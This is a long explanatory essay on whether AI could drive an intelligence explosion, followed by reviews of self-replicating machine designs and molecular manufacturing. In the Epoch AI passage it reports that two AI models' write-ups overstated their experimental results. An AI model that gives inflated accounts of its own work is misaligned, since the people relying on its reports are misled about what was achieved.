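Each doubling of *A* is therefore faster than the last only if *r*, the ratio of *l* to *b*, is above 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three fields of AI research, which average *l* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01. With those values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If doublings start at that pace after full automation, the first nine would take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Infinitely many more doublings would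 follow in less than two months, for a total of 19 months. Chan and colleagues don't expect this to happen and take it as the point where the model breaks down, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

The estimates of *r* are weak. The 90 percent ranges run from 0.7 to 2.1 in one field and from 0.4 to 2.7 in another, so both include values at which progress would fade. Under the equation, when *A* and *E* both grow at steady rates, *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *E*. Ho and Whitfill measured *E* by counting the people who had published in a field, so their estimates depend on where they drew the field's boundaries. The computing used for training also grew quickly over the same years, and some software advances help only at large scale. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from this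 extra computing, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low.

The value of *l*, 1.40, is also odd. It means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas economists usually assume *l* is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Nobody has measured *l* well, and setting it to 1 while keeping the same *r* lowers *b* to about 0.72. The threshold stays the same, but the singularity moves from 19 months after full automation to about 26.

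### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new model has to be ready before it can help to build the next one, and the longest training runs take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time from one model to the next the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite no matter how fast the gains grow. A singularity requires generation times that shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite period.

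Growth without a singularity can still be extremely fast. If *A* starts at 2 and squares itself every three months, it reaches 65,536 after a year and about 10<sup>77</sup> after two. Nothing physical could plausibly reach the second number, so some other limit would have to stop the process first. Ord expects growth to speed up while AI removes human delays from the loop, become a fast exponential once the generation time stops falling, and finally level off near some ceiling. That ceiling could be optimal intelligence, but the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data could come much earlier. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without an explosion, would bring a decade of progress every year.

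*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds chance to the equation. Improvements arrive at random, more often as *A* rises, and each one multiplies *A* by some factor. An explosion is still certain if *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date becomes a range that depends on the size of the improvements. The next table uses the averages of *l* and *b* given above and measures time from full automation.

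| Size of each improvement | Average time to the singularity | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations of the mathematics rather than forecasts. Uncertainty about *r* matters more than chance. When they turn the first of Ho and Whitfill's ranges into a probability distribution, there is a 74 percent chance that *r* is above 1. Even if it is, there is a 15 percent chance that the singularity takes more than five years.

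They also confirm, in a different model, Ord's point that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it removes the singularity. With a three-month delay and the same exponents, *A* would eventually square itself about every six months.

An observer might recognise the acceleration only late. Li and colleagues imagine a monitor who sees every improvement as it arrives and must distinguish accelerating from steady progress with a 5 percent error rate. If each improvement doubles *A*, the monitor needs to see nine of them, which takes about 17 months on average. The singularity would probably follow within another one to three months. If progress comes in 1 percent steps, the monitor needs 130 of them but has an answer in less than seven months, about ten months before the singularity.

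### What the measurements say about the equation

*E* = *kA* holds only when AI does all the research, which AI doesn't yet do. According to figures from Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI can do using a measure called the 50 percent time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested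 models on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach three months of full-time work in early 2028.

This suggests that AI can take over a growing share of *E*, but a time horizon is not a measurement of *A*. Ord compares it to an engineer's mean time between failures. A time horizon could become infinite simply because a model stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. The share of work that AI can't do also matters a great deal. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports METR's results on some tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring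 philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

AI now does well at one kind of judgment, choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems. The same coding agent wrote and ran the code for all the models, so the test isolated their ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used its experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This advantage had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

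This bears on a serious weakness of the equation, which has no term for the computing that experiments use. Millions of AI researchers would have to share the same chips, and most of them might be waiting at any given time. Choosing experiments better would let them learn more from the same chips. But the *TasteVal* problems fit on a single chip and have easily checked answers. They also don't test the ability to decide what to work on, which may be more valuable, because the researchers set the problems themselves. Most of the progress came from shallow or moderate optimisation, with little from new ideas.

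*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. The company Prime Intellect ran a similar contest without internet access, which also produced no fundamentally new method, only variations on published ones.

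If AI can tune existing methods but not invent new ones, then *E* is not proportional to *A*. The AI workforce would soon run out of improvements to make by tuning and have to wait for people to invent a new method. One human method is a small test, though, and AI can be highly inventive in other fields. Li and colleagues recount that in September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Much of the gap between mathematics and AI research may exist because a proof checker can quickly establish with certainty whether a proof is correct, while a new training method may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one.

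METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a measurement of the whole loop. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

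A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Tom Davidson, who contributed to Chan and colleagues' paper, writes in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that the assessment was convincing evidence that full automation was much closer, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards on a fixed supply of chips. None of these measurements gives a value for *b* or *l*. Better estimates would need data on how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, most of which they keep private.

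### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but denies that self-improvement would then take them far beyond it at an accelerating rate.

The main objection is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

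The equation already includes this effect, since any *b* above zero makes each further percentage gain harder. The question is whether a growing workforce can more than offset it. Thorstad's own example of Moore's Law shows that a field can have steeply diminishing returns and still grow explosively once its product does the research. Transistor density grew about five times as fast as the research effort behind it, which gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold. That effort included equipment as well as people, so the figure for labour alone would be lower. Chip progress didn't become explosive, because chips couldn't do the research themselves.

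Thorstad's objections to earlier defences of the idea are stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a constant research effort would keep doubling AI's capability every 18 months. In the equation, this means *b* = 0, so ideas never get harder to find. Bostrom based the assumption on Moore's Law, but keeping up Moore's Law took far more research effort over time. Another philosopher, David Chalmers, proposed that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad points out that one case from the beginning of computing doesn't show what the returns would be after many rounds of improvement.

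The next objection is that bottlenecks would limit the speed-up. If the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time became instantaneous and the rest didn't change, the whole process would run only ten times as fast. Economists apply the same reasoning to entire economies, where they call such tasks weak links. The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold speed-up would already be enormous, and AI may go on to automate the remaining steps. Davidson argues that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of the objection, but not a later shortage of computing power. Chan and colleagues concede that this shortage could be decisive. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments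 and training runs by the same proportion.

Thorstad also points to the physical limits on chips. These affect a software explosion only indirectly, since it would run on existing chips, but software must have a limit too. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does. The explosion would look very different depending on whether it ended after a hundredfold or a billionfold gain in efficiency.

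Finally, Thorstad observes that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Ord partly answers this by noting that chess ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The argument doesn't apply to weather forecasts. Thorstad also challenged believers in a singularity to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon has since grown exponentially, though on a narrow set of tasks.

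### Factories, materials and time

Even an intelligence explosion that followed the equation exactly would produce only software. According to Thorstad, improving the hardware would take energy, mining, capital equipment and manufacturing plants. AI might speed all of these up, but hardly by a factor of thousands overnight. Ord notes that some of the loops through which AI could improve itself, such as rewriting the instructions that guide a model, take seconds, while developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines would take decades.

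Experiments also take time. An AI system can test a change to a program almost at once, but in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. More intelligence could reduce the number of experiments by choosing better ones, as the models in *TasteVal* did, but somebody would still have to run those. Chan and colleagues give vaccines as an example. AI could speed up the design, but people would still have to make the doses, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time. For the same reason, Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology as a whole.

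They also list atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades, citing a later book by Drexler. If such manufacturing is physically possible, a large AI workforce could probably find a workable design sooner than people would. The first machine would still have to be built with ordinary tools before any machine could copy itself.

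## Theory and design studies of self-replicating machines

In theory, a machine can copy itself. John von Neumann worked out how in lectures in 1948 and 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

### Von Neumann's proof of principle

Living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over time they have evolved into more complicated ones. Yet it seems that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes, because it needs both a full description of the product and the equipment to follow that description. By that reasoning, each generation should be simpler than the last.

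To resolve the conflict, von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. There are about a dozen kinds, such as rigid girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and tools that join parts or cut them apart. The machine has three components:

1. The constructor, *A*, reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
2. The copier, *B*, duplicates the description without acting on it.
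3. The controller, *C*, runs the copier, then the constructor, then attaches a copy of the description to the new machine and releases it.

Let φ(*X*) be the description of a machine *X*. Given φ(*X*), the combination *A* + *B* + *C* produces *X* with φ(*X*) attached. Since *X* can be any machine made from these parts, it can be *A* + *B* + *C* itself. The original then produces another *A* + *B* + *C* that carries φ(*A* + *B* + *C*), and the new machine can do the same. The argument isn't circular, because von Neumann specified all three components for an arbitrary *X* before setting *X* to *A* + *B* + *C*.

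The machine has to both read the description and copy it. If it only read the description, its offspring would have no instructions and could not reproduce. If the description also had to describe itself, it would need a description of that description, and so on forever. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that copying avoids this regress because the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. The description therefore only has to cover *A* + *B* + *C*. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann gave the lectures several years before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

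He also allowed for a fourth component, *D*, which could be anything. The machine then makes a *D* with each copy of itself, as a self-replicating factory would have to do to produce goods for people. A random change to the description of *D* passes to later generations, while a change to the description of *A*, *B* or *C* usually leaves the offspring sterile. The design is elaborate partly so that the machine can evolve in this way. A machine that only copies itself can be simpler, and Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits Langton with showing that self-reproduction doesn't require a constructor that can build anything.

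The proof leaves out most of the engineering. It assumes that ready-made parts are freely available and that the machine needs no fuel. Von Neumann said that starting from such parts had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. His later, more rigorous version is even less like a factory, because it takes place on an infinite grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and the machine builds by changing those states. The proof removes a logical objection to self-replicating machines, but it doesn't show that anyone can make one from steel and silicon.

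### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team planned a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself using lunar soil and sunlight (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*). Self-replication was attractive because it promised faster production. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, an earlier working group had calculated that a non-replicating 100-tonne plant on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells.

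The factory that lands, called the seed, weighs 100 tonnes and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots dig up the soil around it. Chemical plants treat the soil with hydrofluoric acid to separate metals and silicon. Other machines cast parts from metal and molten rock, then finish them with lasers. Assembly robots turn the parts into new equipment at the edge of the disc, which grows outwards under a roof of solar cells.

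| Subsystem | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Total | 63 to 146 |

The highest estimate for parts fabrication is about 150 times the lowest, and the team called all its figures crude. It chose a seed mass of 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and partly because some of the chemical equipment could not be made much smaller. The team assumed, rather than calculated, that the seed would copy itself in one year, and then estimated how much equipment this would take.

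A 100-tonne factory that doubled in mass every year would reach 102,400 tonnes in 10 years (100 × 2<sup>10</sup>) and about 105 million tonnes in 20. The NASA schedule is much slower. The seed spends its first year unpacking, and the team counted two calendar years for every working year, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and lunar nights last two weeks. After 20 calendar years there would be 512 units weighing 51,200 tonnes in total, about 1/2,000 of the mass that yearly doubling would produce.

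The team also considered having all the factories work together on each new one. With *N* factories, the next takes 1/*N* of a year, so the total grows about 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling. The report's projected output of a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years" comes from this calculation, which again counts working years and assumes that the factories can divide the work perfectly.

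### Closure and the last few percent

Almost any machine can copy itself if it gets enough help. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a row of robots that are finished except for a fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into the second, making two working robots, but whoever built the second did nearly all the work. Closure measures how much of the work a system does itself, meaning the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply.

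The NASA team proposed to raise closure in four stages. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, much as von Neumann's machine does, and the copy would have to make another copy to prove it was fertile. In the second stage, the robot would also make other products. In the third, it would get only metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth, only ores and soil. The team expected the last two stages to be far harder because the system would also have to make the machines that make the parts.

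The team could calculate how much soil the factory would need for its materials. Suppose an element makes up a share *O* of the factory's mass and a share *I* of the soil's, and the chemical plant recovers a share *E* of it. Each kilogram of factory then requires *O*/(*E* × *I*) kilograms of soil, and the element with the highest figure determines how much the robots must dig. A factory that used the 84 elements of American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The team cut this to 45 kilograms by redesigning the factory to use only 18 elements.

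A 100-tonne copy would therefore take 4,500 tonnes of soil instead of about 300,000. The seed's two mining robots deliver about 77 tonnes a week, so they could dig the smaller amount in a little over one working year, compared with 75 working years for the larger. Most of the digging is for rare elements. In every version the team examined, 14 kilograms of soil or less provided over 90 percent of the materials for a kilogram of factory.

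Parts are harder, because every machine that makes a part has parts of its own. Suppose that making each part on the list adds an average of *a* new parts to it. A list of *n* parts then grows to *n* + *na* + *na*² + …, which adds up to *n*/(1 − *a*) if *a* is less than 1 and otherwise grows without limit. The list doubles at *a* = 0.5 and becomes a hundred times as long at *a* = 0.99.

The team argued that the list must end, since existing industry makes all its own machines from a finite number of parts. This is true of the world economy, which includes billions of people (von Neumann had modelled the growth of such an economy separately). But a finite list can still be far too long for a 100-tonne factory. The team didn't compile the list, and said the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. It made a much stronger case for closure in materials than in parts.

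Electronics are the hardest parts to include. A chip weighs very little, but making it takes extremely pure materials and heavy, precise equipment, all of which the factory must also be able to produce. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the NASA design aimed for full closure of materials, parts and energy, with a chip plant of 7 tonnes. One of today's most advanced chip-printing machines weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the entire seed, though a lunar factory could manage with much simpler chips.

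Measuring closure by weight hides this problem, because a factory that makes 96 percent of its own mass may still be unable to make a working robot. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) sets a separate condition for each class of component, since extra steel cannot make up for missing electronics, motors or measuring instruments.

### What importing the missing parts does to growth

Most designers have proposed importing the parts that are difficult to make, which engineers call "vitamin parts". Freitas and Gilbreath cite studies of space factories that could make 90 to 96 percent of what they needed. At 96 percent, the seed's first doubling takes 4 tonnes of imports. But imports double whenever the factory does, so the twentieth doubling takes 2.1 million tonnes.

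Suppose instead that Earth can send at most 100 tonnes of parts a year. At 96 percent closure, that is enough for 2,500 tonnes of new factory. The factory doubles every year until doubling would mean adding more than 2,500 tonnes, and from then on it grows by 2,500 tonnes a year. The table starts with a working 100-tonne seed and assumes that nobody stockpiles parts.

| Closure by weight | Tonnes after 10 years | Tonnes after 20 years |
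|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 7,600 | 17,600 |
| 96 percent | 15,700 | 40,700 |
| 99 percent | 42,800 | 142,800 |
| 99.9 percent | 102,400 | 1.1 million |
| 100 percent | 102,400 | 105 million |

A factory with 99.9 percent closure keeps up with a fully closed one for the first ten years. By year 20, it has about 1 percent of the fully closed factory's mass, because its growth has become linear.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, start with incomplete closure and complete it in stages. They propose landing 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years, with people on Earth operating the robots. The first machines would make cruder ones from local materials. Later generations would need imported boxes of electronics, then only imported chips, and would finally make the chips themselves.

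In a model by Metzger and colleagues, a lunar industry weighs 156 tonnes by the time it needs nothing more from Earth. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes of imports, it could reach 40,000 tonnes. They call the assessment very rough. The hardest step depends on their forecast that, after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build chip-printing machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth.

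Other designers avoid the problem. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes mechanical controls made with eighteenth- and nineteenth-century methods, which suit repetitive work but could hardly run advanced AI. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), the factory imports its most complicated machinery and has human operators, whose numbers must grow with it.

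On Earth, lorries can deliver imports, so a robot factory could go much longer without making its own chips. Chip production in the rest of the economy would still have to expand as fast as the factory, or the supply of chips would limit the factory's growth.

### Replicating probes

Robert Freitas, who worked on the NASA design, later surveyed the field with the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The book covers designs from von Neumann's automata and lunar factories to molecular machines. It also distinguishes closure of materials and parts from closure of information. NASA's factory could have made all its own hardware while people on Earth sent the instructions, so self-replication doesn't require superhuman AI. The book is the best guide to the designs, but it isn't an independent test of them, because Freitas had created several of them.

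The most ambitious use of these designs is a plan to colonise other galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examined how puzzling it is that humans have seen no aliens. They described probes that would land on an asteroid or planet in another galaxy and build more probes from the material there. By their calculation, about six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to start colonising the entire reachable universe.

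That figure depends on a replicator that weighs only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg based their upper limit of 500 tonnes on a probe that Freitas designed in 1980, which would need 500 years to copy itself. Their lower limit, about 4 × 10<sup>-18</sup> kilograms, came from a Drexler-style molecular assembler by Merkle and Freitas. They chose 30 grams mainly by comparison with nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns.

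The choice matters a great deal because a probe has to carry the fuel to slow itself down. At half the speed of light, a fission-powered probe with a 30-gram replicator needs a launch mass of about 31 tonnes. Launch mass is proportional to payload, so Freitas's 500-tonne replicator would need about 520 million tonnes. The energy needed rises by the same factor, from six hours of the Sun's output to about 11,000 years of it. That is still short by astronomical standards, so the argument about aliens still holds, but it is little evidence of what people could build soon.

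Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task a person can perform. On that basis, they treat AI and self-replicators as plausible over "the next few millennia". In a newer model, described in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping assumes that working probes exist. He considers only when they first set out, how fast they travel and how often they spread to a new galaxy.

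### Exploratory engineering as a method

In an approach they call exploratory engineering, Armstrong and Sandberg look for technologies that are compatible with known physics and that people cannot build now but could plausibly build one day. They consider it much easier to show that a machine is physically possible than to estimate when, how or whether anyone could build it.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) defends the method with two successes. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Arthur C. Clarke proposed, about 19 years early, that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals around the world. Epoch AI concedes that it selected these examples and that a list of failed attempts might look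 much worse.

Tsiolkovsky also had an unusually simple problem, because he could tell a feasible rocket from a hopeless one with a single equation. Apart from losses to gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its fuelled mass divided by its empty mass. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so a rocket that burns them must weigh about 13 times as much full as empty to reach the 11.2 kilometres per second needed to escape the Earth. A gunpowder rocket, with an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre per second, would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much full as empty.

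No such equation exists for a self-replicating factory, in which thousands of processes have to supply one another and a single missing one can stop the copying. The NASA team's soil calculation comes closest, and is convincing because it uses the measured composition of lunar soil. The estimates for fabrication and assembly rest much more on judgement. More than four decades later, nobody has built a general-purpose factory that copies itself from raw materials, although researchers have made simpler replicators that work with prepared parts. The lack of such a factory is weak evidence against the idea, since nobody has funded a full attempt.

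Epoch AI quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. It replies that researchers have studied how capable AI might become but have hardly ever estimated how long a given number of AI workers would need to develop a specific technology. Epoch AI could think of only one public attempt, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could double in weeks.

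An estimate of this kind for the lunar factory would have to separate design from testing. AI workers might compile the missing parts list quickly, because most of that work is calculation. They would then have to run the acid plants, furnaces and chip-making equipment together long enough to find out what breaks, and add to the list the machines that make each replacement part.

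## Molecular manufacturing: the design calculations and the chemists' objections

The lunar factory's parts list is long partly because casting metal, refining silicon and making chips all take different machines. Molecular manufacturing would do most of that work with one process. A machine that can bond small molecules wherever a design calls for them could in principle make its own gears, motors and computers. That would make closure much easier, and because the machines are so small, they should also work very fast. Chemists and physicists have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone can build them.

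### From the assembler to the desktop factory

The assembler Drexler described in 1986 is a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his description, in which the assembler contains about a million atoms, enough for ten thousand moving parts. Conveyors bring it molecules, and a device reads instructions from a molecular tape. The arm presses each molecule against the unfinished product, where a chemical reaction bonds it in place. To make a system that could copy itself, Drexler added more arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer of about 100 million atoms. The total came to less than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to leave a wide margin for error.

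*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, replaced this sketch with engineering calculations. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a charity evaluator's review of the field, lists the book's main targets. Each device would place reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, more than a million times a second. A factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and the number of factories could double in the same time. The book's computers would perform 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second per watt, so they could match the computing power of one brain, on Kurzweil's estimate, using about a watt.

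By 2003 Drexler was describing a desktop factory with no free-roaming machines. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters in which he explained that it would work much like an ordinary factory. The smallest devices would bond molecules into tiny parts, and larger devices would join those into bigger parts until the product was large enough to hold. Such a factory could still build another factory, so it counts as a self-replicating machine, but somebody would have to supply it with purified chemicals, power and cooling. It also couldn't make every possible object, and Drexler told GiveWell that the proposal doesn't include a "universal assembler" of that kind.

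### Why small machines should be fast

The tip of a one-metre robot arm, moving at one metre per second, takes a second to travel the arm's length. If the arm is a millionth as long and its tip moves at the same speed, this takes a millionth of a second, so the arm can work a million times as often. It handles much smaller parts, but a kilogram of machinery contains correspondingly more arms, so each kilogram produces a million times as much in the same time.

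*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) uses an arm from Drexler's *Nanosystems* that has about 4 million atoms and a tip that moves at one centimetre per second. At 10 nanometres per movement, the arm can make a million movements a second. If it placed one atom with each movement, in four seconds it would place as many atoms as it contains. A complete replicator would take longer to copy itself because most of it isn't arms. Drexler's billion-atom version would need 1,000 seconds, about as long as the fastest bacteria take.

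All this requires the arm to place molecules accurately, but heat makes every part of it vibrate. If the arm holds its tip with stiffness *s*, the tip's typical displacement in any one direction is √(*kT*/*s*), where *T* is absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose, for illustration, that a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres out of place, about two-thirds of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. The table gives the results at room temperature.

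| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Chance of an error | Errors in a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 1 in 8 | 120 million |
| 5 | 0.029 | 1 in 2,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in a million | 900 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 4 in a trillion | almost always none |

Small differences in stiffness change the error rate enormously, so Drexler's designs use diamond and similar materials. He relies on redundancy to handle parts that still fail, as in ordinary engineering.

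The designs also need a near-perfect vacuum, because a stray molecule of water or oxygen could bond to an exposed tool and ruin it. Manufacturing would also give off a lot of heat. Freitas cites Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product, for designs that aren't specially adapted to save energy. At that rate, a one-kilogram factory that made its own mass in 10,000 seconds would give off 10 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric kettles, and one that took 1,000 seconds would give off 100 kilowatts.

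### What stops the doubling

Drexler imagined the billion-atom replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. If the replicators were mostly carbon, the 69 billion present after ten hours would together weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. After 18 hours they would weigh a tonne, after 30 hours as much as all life on Earth, and after 38 hours as much as the Earth itself. But if the bottle held a kilogram of usable chemicals, the replicators would use them up in about fifteen and a half hours.

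Desktop factories that copied themselves would run out of power within days. If one kilogram of factory doubled every 10,000 seconds, it would become about a million tonnes after 30 doublings, or three and a half days. At 10 kilowatts per kilogram, the factories would then need more than half the power that humanity now uses. After that, they could multiply only as fast as people, or the factories themselves, built new power stations.

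The frightening case is a replicator that can work outside a container because it takes both its materials and its energy from living things. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust in days, and called this the gray goo problem. Freitas was the first to analyse it in quantitative detail. If nothing else limited it, a replicator of 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds could convert the world's 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of living matter into copies of itself in about two hours.

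Freitas then described what would limit the replicators. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would take about a month to cover the planet from one starting point, though an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut this to 40 minutes. Scarce elements would slow the copying. Drexler's published designs contain 4 to 8 percent sulphur, compared with 0.2 percent in the human body, so waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. Energy would also be scarce, since building a kilogram of replicator takes 100 megajoules and burning a kilogram of wood releases only about 19.

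Waste heat is harder to avoid. A warmer Earth radiates more heat into space, and in Freitas's model a 4°C rise adds about 10<sup>16</sup> watts, about 500 times humanity's energy use. If building a kilogram of replicators takes 100 megajoules, this limit allows 100 million kilograms to be built each second. The total mass then grows linearly, however fast each machine can copy itself, and converting all living matter takes about 20 months.

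The 20-month estimate depends on assumptions about temperature and efficiency. Replicators that could tolerate an average surface temperature of 100°C would finish in about two weeks, and ones that needed only 1 megajoule per kilogram could finish in six days with a rise of 4°C. Freitas considered such efficiency unlikely, since even photosynthesis takes in about 38 megajoules for every kilogram of carbon it fixes. So heat wouldn't necessarily prevent the destruction of the biosphere, but it would probably give people warning. Freitas also thought it highly unlikely that anyone could create such machines by accident, because a machine that can digest every kind of living matter would be very hard to design.

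Drexler came to the same view. "Safe exponential manufacturing", a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, stressed the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic replicators, according to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded. Manufacturers have no reason to build a free-roaming replicator, because it has to carry its own chemical plant, power supply and instructions, none of which helps it make products for people. Drexler said that year that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". He and Phoenix told GiveWell that runaway replicators were physically possible but that someone would have to design them deliberately, and that cheap mass-produced weapons were a more likely and earlier danger.

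### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought none of these machines would ever exist. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he argued that the bonds at a reaction site depend on the exact position of every atom nearby. An assembler would therefore have to control all those atoms at once, with a separate finger for each. But the site is only about a nanometre across, so fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger that carried it and often not come off in the right place.

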